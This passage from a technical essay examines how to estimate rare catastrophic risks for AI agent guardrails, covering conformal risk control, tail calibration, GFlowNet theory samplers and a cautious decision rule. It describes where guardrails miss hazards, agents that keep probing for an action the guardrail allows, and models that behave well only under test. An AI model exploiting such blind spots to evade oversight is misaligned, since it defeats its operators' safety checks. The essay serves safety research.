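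Parulekar and Liu also multiply each loss by p^(a−2), so that errors of the same ratio give about the same loss at any probability. When a is 1.5, with their choice of s, the loss is 3.0 for both tenfold errors in the example and about 1,065 for an estimate of zero. When a is 2, the loss is 6.7 for the tenfold underestimate, 1.4 for the tenfold overestimate, and about 3 million for an estimate of zero. For audits of catastrophic risk, they suggest setting a between 3 and 6 and giving extra weight to the rarest events. When a is 3, the loss for a tenfold underestimate is 100 times the loss for a tenfold overestimate.

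They argue that the multiplication creates no incentive to misreport, because reporting the exact probability still gets the best score. But an estimator that is uncertain about the true probability can still score better by misreporting. In the example with two possible risks, an estimate of one in 10 million minimises the weighted loss with a at 1.5, and the same estimate minimises log-space error. With a at 2 and no extra weight on rare events, the multiplier is always one, so misreporting no longer helps.

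### When the penalty changes the winner

Parulekar and Liu used the SPB loss to compare two activation-based methods, QLD and their own GA-AMLS, on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The table gives the average losses, which can be compared only between methods at the same setting.

| Model | QLD, a = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, a = 1.5 | QLD, a = 2 | GA-AMLS, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 7.9 | 670 |
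| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates (a = 1.5), GA-AMLS had the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. With a = 2, QLD had the lower loss in all 24. QLD usually overestimates, which adds little to the loss at this setting, while GA-AMLS sometimes underestimates by a factor of thousands.

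Such reversals are normal, because proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data (*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, 2025). A tester should therefore choose the penalty before seeing the results, based on how much harm each kind of error would do.

For a guardrail against catastrophe, underestimates are far worse than overestimates, which favours QLD because it tends to overestimate. But this bias is a side effect of QLD's assumptions and does not always hold. With a set to 2, even a thousandfold overestimate produces a loss of only 5.9, yet QLD's average loss on hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model was about 14,600. QLD must therefore have underestimated at least one token's probability by a factor of more than 14,000.

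An operator who rejects actions above a fixed risk threshold C also needs to know which estimation errors would change the decision. If C is one in a million, an action with a true risk of one in 10 million is still correctly allowed when its risk is estimated at one in a billion. But estimating a risk of two in a million as one in two million lets a dangerous action through, although the error is only a factor of four. A comparison of estimators for a guardrail should therefore include many events with probabilities close to C.

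### When nobody knows the true probability

Even on small models, the true probabilities are uncertain. Wu and Hilton estimated them from 2^32 random inputs, which leaves a relative error of about 48% when the reference value is one in a billion and 15% when it is one in 100 million. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer clearly outperformed QLD under equal penalties, especially on the two-layer model. It still did better on all three models among tokens that occurred 50 to 200 times, whose reference values are fairly reliable.

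For a real catastrophe, there is no count of events to check the estimate against. A tester can score estimates against outcomes only if enough events happen. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking in advance whether the expected amount of data could be enough to tell two forecasts apart. One of its tests used 2,000 to 20,000 forecasts of events with a probability of 0.001, so 2 to 20 earthquakes were expected. At a probability of one in a million, it would take 2 million to 20 million forecasts to expect the same number of events.

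One substitute for real deployment is a simulator. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents that operate phones, using a closed environment with 42 installed apps. Human annotators and an automated judge labeled each step after seeing the user's goal, the screen and the proposed action, but not what happened next, so the labels recorded only whether a step looked harmful. The researchers also chose how common harmful tasks were, putting 150 harmful and 150 harmless ones in their benchmark. Applying such results to real deployments requires assuming that the agent behaves the same way outside the simulator, that the labels are right, and that the simulator includes the ways serious harm could happen.

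Testers can also replay logs of an agent's past actions and check where a guardrail would have stopped it. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) proves that a replay matches live use if the guardrail has no effect on the agent before it first blocks an action, and the agent and its environment otherwise behave identically. Warnings or retries can change what the agent does next, so a replay is weak evidence of how well the guardrail would stop an agent that keeps searching for an action it will allow.

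Near misses offer another route, by splitting the probability into two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(near miss) × P(catastrophe given a near miss)

In the server example, suppose agents delete the only working copy of some customer records 20 times in a million deletions, and the offline backup saves the data each time. If the backup fails once in 1,000 uses, the rate found earlier in practice runs, the estimated risk of permanent loss is 2 in 100 million per deletion. This assumes that every permanent loss starts with the same kind of accident, and that the backup is as reliable in a real accident as in practice. An attacker who destroys the records and the backup together would violate both assumptions.

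Milder harms can serve as precursors if they have the same causes as severe ones. Suppose a million actions have led to 100 incidents that cost more than $10,000, and ten of these cost more than $100,000. If the number of incidents keeps falling tenfold with each tenfold increase in cost, the probability of an incident above $1 billion is one in a billion per action. But if 15% of incidents actually remain at each step, a sample of 100 still has about a 10% chance of containing ten or fewer above $100,000, and the one-in-a-billion estimate would be nearly eight times too low. The pattern may also change at higher costs.

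### Testing calibration in the tail

Forecasters of floods and storms have developed tests for extreme events. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) separately check how often an outcome exceeds a high threshold and by how much.

The first check uses the occurrence ratio:

occurrence ratio = number of times the threshold was exceeded ÷ sum of the forecast probabilities

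A ratio above one means the forecasts were too low. The second check uses only the cases above the threshold and compares their sizes with the forecasts. If the forecasts are right, about 10% of these outcomes should fall in the top tenth of the range predicted for such cases, 10% in the next tenth, and so on.

Allen and colleagues applied both checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts from 112 European weather stations. They compared two ways of correcting the raw forecasts, one based on a logistic distribution and one on a distribution from extreme value theory. The logistic version was about 1% more accurate on a standard average score, but its forecasts of heavy rain were badly calibrated. The extreme-value version did much better on heavy rain, though it did not pass every statistical test.

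An average score can miss errors in a forecast's tail. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that, for any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can score almost as well on average as the true distribution. They show that using several rules at once does not solve the problem.

A guardrail's harm estimates concern yes-or-no events, so only the occurrence ratio applies directly. If a predictor assigns each of 300,000 actions a risk of one in a million, the expected number of harms is 0.3 and the chance of two or more is about 4%. If the true risk is ten times higher, that chance rises to 80%. The test can therefore detect a tenfold underestimate with fewer trials than confirming the estimate by the rule of three would take. But it can do so only after real harm has occurred, so it is suitable for harms such as lost files but not for catastrophes.

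The ratio can also look right when individual estimates are wrong. A forecaster who gives the same long-run probability of heavy rain every day can pass this check, and so could a guardrail that assigns the same average risk to a pancake recipe and toxin instructions. Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the checks within groups of similar cases, but this requires enough extreme events in each group.

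The highest rainfall threshold was 15 mm, which rain reaches about once in 200 observations. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance per forecast, the full set of 81,548 forecasts would have less than a 10% chance of containing even one case. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) builds tail calibration into training, but developers still have to check the result at a threshold low enough that some observations reach it.

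### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects a predictor's outputs using past outcomes. In a simple version, the developer groups actions with similar estimates and replaces each estimate with the frequency of harm in its group. If 10 million actions had an estimated risk of one in a million and 100 of them caused harm, the corrected estimate is one in 100,000.

As with naive sampling, estimating a true risk of one in a million to within about 10% would take 100 million correctly labelled actions. A sample of only 100,000 would probably contain no harms, so correcting the model's estimate to match it would replace even a good estimate with zero. A developer can fit a smooth curve to more common harms and extend it to rarer ones, but the result depends on the curve's shape.

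This kind of recalibration also cannot separate two actions with the same original estimate. If the predictor gives one in a million to both the recipe and the toxin instruction, both get the same corrected estimate.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a guardrail's threshold without requiring accurate probabilities. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed the general method. For a guardrail with a risk budget b, it works as follows:

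1. Collect n past actions, each with the predictor's score and a label for whether it was harmful.
2. For each possible threshold, count the harmful actions that the guardrail would have released, and call this number k.
3. Calculate (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1).
4. Use the highest threshold for which the result is at most b.

The extra 1 in the numerator is there in case the next action is harmful. The method assumes that the past actions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The next action is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1 actions, so the probability that it is both harmful and released is at most b. The bound holds even if the predictor's scores are poor, although the guardrail may then block most useful actions.

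Feng and colleagues used 1,075 calibration cases with a budget of 5%, which allows up to 52 harmful releases. The lowest budget that n cases can support is 1 ÷ (n + 1), or about 0.1% here. A budget of one in a million needs at least 999,999 labelled actions, with no harmful releases among them. With fewer cases, no threshold qualifies and the guardrail has to block everything.

Published tests use much looser budgets. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tried error budgets from 5% to 30% on eight benchmarks, and at 5% it found a valid threshold on only one. Yu and colleagues used 492 complete agent runs for calibration. At their strictest budgets, the guardrails stopped almost every run for one of the two models.

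The budget limits an average, whereas C applies to each action. With a budget of one in a million, conformal risk control would therefore almost certainly let the chatbot in the earlier example release every reply, including its toxin instructions. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses a similar problem in agents' commands, where many harmless fields can hide errors in a rare but dangerous one, such as the recipient of a payment. It sets a separate threshold for each type of field but pools the rarest types because they have too few examples.

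The unit of the average also matters, because one harmful action among many harmless ones barely changes the rate per action. Yu and colleagues tested a guardrail that limited harm per action. Harm per action stayed within the limit, but at three of the four settings they report, the share of episodes with harm was the same as with no guardrail (13.3% at two settings and 22.5% at the third).

The standard guarantee also requires that a stricter threshold never causes more harm. That requirement can fail if, for example, blocking an agent halfway through a repair leaves a server in a dangerous state. For such cases, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee, in which the risk can exceed the budget by an amount on the order of √(ln m ÷ n), where m is the number of thresholds considered and n is the number of cases. With 100 thresholds, reducing this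 excess to one in a million would take trillions of cases.

If harm has a measurable size, extreme value theory can extend conformal methods beyond the data. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, do this for river floods, where ordinary conformal intervals become infinitely wide at very high confidence levels. They fit a curve to the largest forecast errors and extrapolate from it. The curve can underestimate the true extremes, so they use the upper end of a confidence interval, which still depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

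None of these corrections can reveal a hazard that is missing from the data. Suppose one request in 10 million triggers a catastrophic action that the predictor considers safe. A million calibration cases have about a 90% chance of containing no such request, in which case the method chooses the same threshold as if the hazard did not exist. The hazard also fits within a risk budget of one in a million, because it adds only one in 10 million to the average risk. Yet a service with a billion requests a day would receive about 100 that trigger the catastrophic action.

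## Can these methods set a Bayesian guardrail's threshold?

The estimation methods cannot set the rejection threshold C on their own, because C depends on how valuable an action is, how bad a catastrophe would be and how many risky actions the operator expects. They can help estimate that number of actions, and they can improve the harm estimate that the guardrail compares with C. How much they help depends on which event is rare.

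| What is rare | Server example | Method that could help | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, under every plausible theory | A disk fault destroys the records in one deletion in 10 million | Splitting the harm into more common steps; importance sampling inside a simulation | A theory that a computer can run |
| Posterior weight of the theory that predicts harm | The folder almost certainly holds temporary files, but it may hold the only copy of the records | Importance sampling over theories | A sampler that finds the theory and gives its weight |
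| Queries on which the predictor errs | The predictor misjudges one unusual command | A search for estimates that contradict each other | The exact posterior to compare with |
| Harmful proposals from the guarded model | The agent hardly ever proposes to erase a backup | Importance sampling, activation-based estimates or extrapolation | The distribution of real requests |

The published tests on language models measured how often a model produces a certain output, so they are mainly relevant to harmful proposals. A Bayesian guardrail also has to find the improbable theory under which an action is dangerous.

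### A theory with a weight of one in 10,000

The following example is invented and does not come from any published test. An agent proposes an action, and C is one in 100,000. One theory has a posterior weight of one in 10,000 and puts the probability of harm at 0.5. All the other theories put it close to zero. The posterior probability of harm is then

10^−4 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^−5

This is five times C, so the guardrail should block the action.

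Suppose the guardrail draws 1,000 theories at random, according to their posterior weights, and averages their harm probabilities. The chance that the harmful theory never turns up is

(1 − 10^−4)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

About 90% of the time, the estimate is therefore close to zero and the guardrail releases the action. In most of the other runs, the theory is drawn once and the estimate is ten times too high. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about a million draws.

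Now suppose a proposal distribution draws the harmful theory 10% of the time. Each appearance gets a weight of 10^−4 ÷ 0.1, or 0.001. In 1,000 draws the theory appears about 100 times, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.001 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000, which is the correct 5 × 10^−5. The typical relative error is about 10%.

This calculation works only if the guardrail has the right posterior weight for the theory. If that weight could be ten times too high or too low, the estimate could be anywhere from 5 in a million to 5 in 10,000. C lies within that range, so more draws would not settle the decision.

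A guardrail with a reliable weight does not need the average. No theory can contribute less than zero, so a single theory that contributes 5 × 10^−5 proves that the posterior probability of harm is above C. As with the tree search for harmful replies, the search gives a lower bound, which can justify blocking an action but not releasing one.

### What a learned sampler has to provide

A GFlowNet, the kind of network that could propose theories for Scientist AI, builds a theory piece by piece. If the theories are texts written from left to right, training aims for this balance:

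Z × (probability of writing the theory) = (prior weight) × (probability of the data under the theory)

The network learns Z during training. If the balance holds for every theory, Z equals the sum of the right-hand side over all theories, the sum that makes the exact posterior intractable. Dividing the right-hand side for one theory by Z gives that theory's posterior weight. A well-trained GFlowNet could therefore supply both the draws and the weights that importance sampling needs.

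In practice, training enforces the balance only on the theories that the network happens to write. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, explain why this leaves gaps. The usual loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. Once the network has fitted the theories that are easy to reach, the remaining loss comes from the hard ones, multiplied by how rarely the network visits them. For the theory with a weight of one in 10,000, this has an odd effect:

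| How much too rarely the network writes the theory | Frequency of visits | Loss per visit | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 in 100,000 | 5.3 | 0.00005 |
| 100 times | 1 in a million | 21 | 0.00002 |
| 10,000 times | 1 in 100 million | 85 | 0.0000008 |

The worst underestimate has the lowest average loss, so a developer who watched only the loss would take it for progress.

Developers can also train the network on theories from other sources, because the balance should hold however a theory was produced. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to pass samples between networks without reweighting them. Safety engineers could write theories of harm and add them to the training data. But Dall'Antonia and colleagues warn that the signal from hard cases stays weak or noisy if those cases remain a tiny share of the data.

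### Missed modes in experiments

GFlowNets often miss some modes (regions of high probability), even in simple problems. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) uses a chain of states with a large reward at the far end, where the network either stops or moves on at each state. Training on the network's own samples did not converge in a reasonable number of steps. A network that began by stopping half the time would get through 20 states only about once in a million attempts. To address this, the paper adds a second network that explores where the first one's loss is high.

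Dall'Antonia and colleagues tested GFlowNets on a 31-by-31 grid. When the reward formed two rings, a single network learned the inner ring and missed the outer one. They then froze that network and trained a second on the reward the first had not captured, which cut the error more than sixfold.

This approach might suit a search for harmful theories. Once the first network accounts for the ordinary theories, a harmful theory with a weight of one in 10,000 could stand out in what remains. But if the first network is off by 1% across the ordinary theories, its errors add up to about 100 times the harmful theory's weight.

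The results were also less consistent on a practical task, designing short proteins that kill microbes. When training was noisiest, a single network found about 5,000 promising candidates on average. Adding a second network raised the average to about 60,000 with one version of the method and lowered it to about 160 with another.

Younis and colleagues trained up to 64 networks at once, using a classifier to give each network its own region to search. One task was to find 1,024 target crop genotypes among about a million possible ones. With 64 networks, the best method found 39% of the targets, compared with 31% for independent networks and 20% for networks that shared all their updates. Each group drew about 262 million samples, roughly 250 times the number of possible genotypes. Even a perfect sampler would seldom have drawn the targets with a low reward, but the same is true of a harmful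 theory with a small posterior weight.

On a task with a few tiny, isolated modes, no method gained from more networks, because the hard part was reaching any mode at all. However, an evolutionary method found every mode with up to eight networks. A theory of an unprecedented catastrophe could well resemble one of these isolated modes.

Overall accuracy scores would not show that such a theory was missing. In one test by Younis and colleagues, four networks together matched the target distribution with a relative entropy of 0.00015. Leaving out a theory with a weight of one in 10,000 would produce a relative entropy of 0.0001, which is smaller than the error in that test.

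### Searching for harm on purpose

Bengio and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that a guardrail could find a cautious theory by sampling theories at a low or annealed temperature. Suppose each theory's score is its posterior weight multiplied by its harm probability. At a temperature of one, the sampler draws theories in proportion to this score, and at lower temperatures it concentrates on those with the highest scores. Annealing starts at a high temperature, so that the sampler can move freely between theories, and lowers it gradually.

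Sampling in proportion to this score would be the perfect proposal for estimating harm. In the invented example, it would draw the harmful theory almost every time. But a sample of only harmful theories doesn't show how plausible they are compared with ordinary ones. A guardrail that rescaled the weights within that sample to add up to one would estimate the probability of harm at 0.5.

Two GFlowNets could provide the comparison. Developers would train one on the ordinary posterior and the other on the same scores multiplied by the harm probability. The posterior probability of harm is then

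P_n(harm) = (Z of the harm-weighted network) ÷ (Z of the ordinary network)

In the example this ratio is 5 × 10^−5, and the guardrail would make the right decision as long as its estimate was less than five times too low. Neither Dall'Antonia and colleagues nor Younis and colleagues tested this use. If the harm-weighted network misses the theory, the ratio is too low and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. The harm probabilities also change with each action, so the network would have to learn a search that works for any given action, or repeat a slow search for each one.

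### What the Explainer would have to do

LawZero's 2026 design samples the Explainer's statements instead of complete theories. According to Bengio and colleagues, the Explainer can add a chain or graph of how the statements depend on each other, and the predictor's probabilities determine how often each statement is sampled as true.

Sampling in this way can miss a hazard even when the Explainer has proposed the right statement. Suppose the statement is "the folder holds the only copy", and the predictor gives it a probability of one in 10,000. In 1,000 samples, there is a 90% chance that the statement never comes out true. The guardrail can avoid this by calculating both cases:

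Q(only copy) × Q(harm given only copy) + Q(other copies) × Q(harm given other copies)

This takes three queries to the predictor instead of a thousand samples. Ten true-or-false statements have 1,024 combinations, which is manageable, but thirty have more than a billion. With that many combinations, the guardrail could make the dangerous statements true in a fixed share of samples and reweight the results.

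Averaging over several sets of statements can also hide a hazard. Suppose one set in 100 includes the statement about the only copy and gives a harm probability of 5 × 10^−5, while the other 99 give 10^−7. The average is about 6 × 10^−7, well below C. If the predictor's probabilities were consistent, every set would give the same answer, so a difference this large means some estimates are wrong. A cautious guardrail could use the highest estimate, but this would often exaggerate the risk if the estimates were noisy.

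These methods don't help if the Explainer never proposes the hazard. The 2026 paper requires a minimum share of the training weight to go to the kinds of harm query that the guardrail uses. The predictor would therefore train on questions about harm, but a rare hazard could still be absent from nearly all of them.

The Explainer looks more promising when harm is improbable under every theory, because it can break a rare event into more common steps. In the earlier near-miss example, it could separate the loss of the working copy from the failure of the backup. Long chains of steps are less reliable because the errors multiply. If each of ten steps is underestimated by a factor of 1.5, the final estimate is too low by a factor of about 58.

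### Harms that no program can check

Wu and Hilton define their estimation problem with a distribution of inputs, a model, and a formal yes-or-no test of the model's output. A guardrail against real harm lacks both the distribution and the test. Whether instructions for making a toxin hurt someone depends on what happens after the reply, so no program can determine it from the text. No one can specify how likely each possible request is, especially when attackers choose some of them.

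A theory could supply both in principle. In the 2026 paper's mathematics, a theory is a program that turns random numbers into events, including harm. An importance sampler could run the program with random numbers that make harm common, then reweight the results to estimate the probability of harm under that theory. The estimate would be useful only if the theory is roughly right. The predictor also gives its answers without writing out any such program.

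Without P_n, a tester cannot directly count the predictor's dangerous mistakes, but can look for contradictions in its answers. For example, the quick mode might put a risk below C while the slower mode puts it above. The predictor might also give "the records are lost and the backup failed" a higher probability than "the records are lost", although the first cannot be more likely than the second. A program can check for both kinds of contradiction, so a tester could use importance sampling to estimate how often they occur. But if the predictor misses a hazard in every related query, its answers may never contradict each other.

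Wu and Hilton suggest a way to detect a model that behaves well only in tests, even when the distribution of requests is unknown. The tester would use a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive. They add that the definition of catastrophe must then be so strict that the model could not satisfy it by accident.

A wide distribution can show that a catastrophe is possible, but not how often it would happen in real use. If the distribution assigns a certain attack a probability of one in a billion, but real attackers send it once in every 100,000 requests, the estimated rate for that attack would be 10,000 times too low.

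### Testing a guardrail on rare proposals

The methods are closest to practical use for measuring how often the guarded model proposes something harmful. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, can become an importance sampling method if the tester can compute the weights.

The same samples can test the guardrail. A tester could use a less safe version of the agent to produce 100 harmful proposals, then run the guardrail on each. If all the proposals have equal weights and the guardrail blocks every one, its miss rate is below about 3% by the rule of three. If the original agent proposes a harmful action once in every 10 million actions, the guardrail would then let through fewer than about 3 harmful actions per billion.

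An operator can also use the behaviour rate to set C. The chatbot service with 365,000 risky replies a year needed a C of about 3 in 100 million to keep the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1%. The training-based method of Yang and colleagues was usually accurate to within a factor of about 16 for very rare events. If the number of risky replies could be 16 times higher, C would have to fall below 2 in a billion.

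These figures apply only to the agent and requests the tester used, not to an agent that keeps trying after each refusal.

### A cautious decision rule

A guardrail could use the lower bound to block actions and a separate upper bound to release them. It first adds up the contributions of all the harmful theories it has found, and blocks the action if the total is above C. Otherwise it calculates

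U = k × S + f × g

- S is an upper confidence limit on the sampled harm estimate, which covers sampling error.
- k is the largest factor by which the predictor is likely to underestimate harm.
- f is the chance that the calculation fails for this kind of action, for example because the sampler missed a theory or k was too small.
- g is the probability of harm if the calculation fails.

The guardrail releases the action only if U is below C. Otherwise, it abstains, asks a person or collects more evidence. The floor, f × g, comes from Ord and colleagues' argument that a risk estimate is only as good as the reasoning behind it. The table uses C = 1 in 100,000, k = 10 and f = 1 in 1,000.

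| Action | S | g | U | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a pancake recipe | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1.1 in 100 million | Release |
| Delete a folder that has an offline backup | 2 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in a million | Release |
| Run a new command on the only copy of some records | 5 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 15 in a million | Ask a person |

The new command needs approval even though its estimated risk is 20 times below C.

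Sampling error is the easiest part to control once the sampler can find the harmful theory. A 95% confidence limit is too weak, because it fails one time in 20. But in the example where the theory appeared 100 times, a limit that fails about one time in a million is just 45% above the estimate.

The other quantities are harder to measure. An operator can estimate k from harms that are common enough to count, but the predictor may be less accurate for rarer ones. To estimate f, engineers could plant hazards on test servers and count how many the guardrail misses. If it caught all 3,000, f would be below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of hazard the engineers had thought of. For future work, Bengio and colleagues suggest a separate estimator of the predictor's error, which would make the guardrail stricter when the error could be large.

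### The cost in blocked actions

Suppose the values of S for an agent's actions are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a trillion to one in 10,000, a range of eight factors of ten. If we leave out f × g, a guardrail with a C of one in 100,000 stops an eighth of all actions when k is 1, a quarter when k is 10 and three eighths when k is 100.

If the agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, each tenfold increase in k sends another 1,250 to human reviewers. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 104 hours a day, or the work of 13 people. Long tasks are the most likely to be interrupted. If the guardrail stops each step independently, a 20-step task has about a 7% chance of finishing without interruption when an eighth of steps are stopped, and a 0.3% chance when a quarter are.

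A reviewer cannot tell by looking whether a risk is one in 100,000 or one in a million, but they can open the folder or make a backup. Either could lower the risk enough to let the action go ahead.

Extra caution does not always make the system safer. In the gambling-machine experiment, guardrails with a moderate plausibility cut-off α performed much like the guardrail that averaged over the posterior. Some settings led to more explosions and lower earnings than averaging did, while others led to fewer explosions and higher earnings.

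The term f × g also limits which actions the guardrail can release, and better sampling cannot remove that limit. If f is one in 1,000 and C is one in 100,000, the guardrail can never release an action with a g of 1% or more, however low its estimated risk. If C is one in a million, the limit on g falls to 0.1%. To release more actions, the operator has to lower f through further testing or lower g by limiting the damage an action could do.
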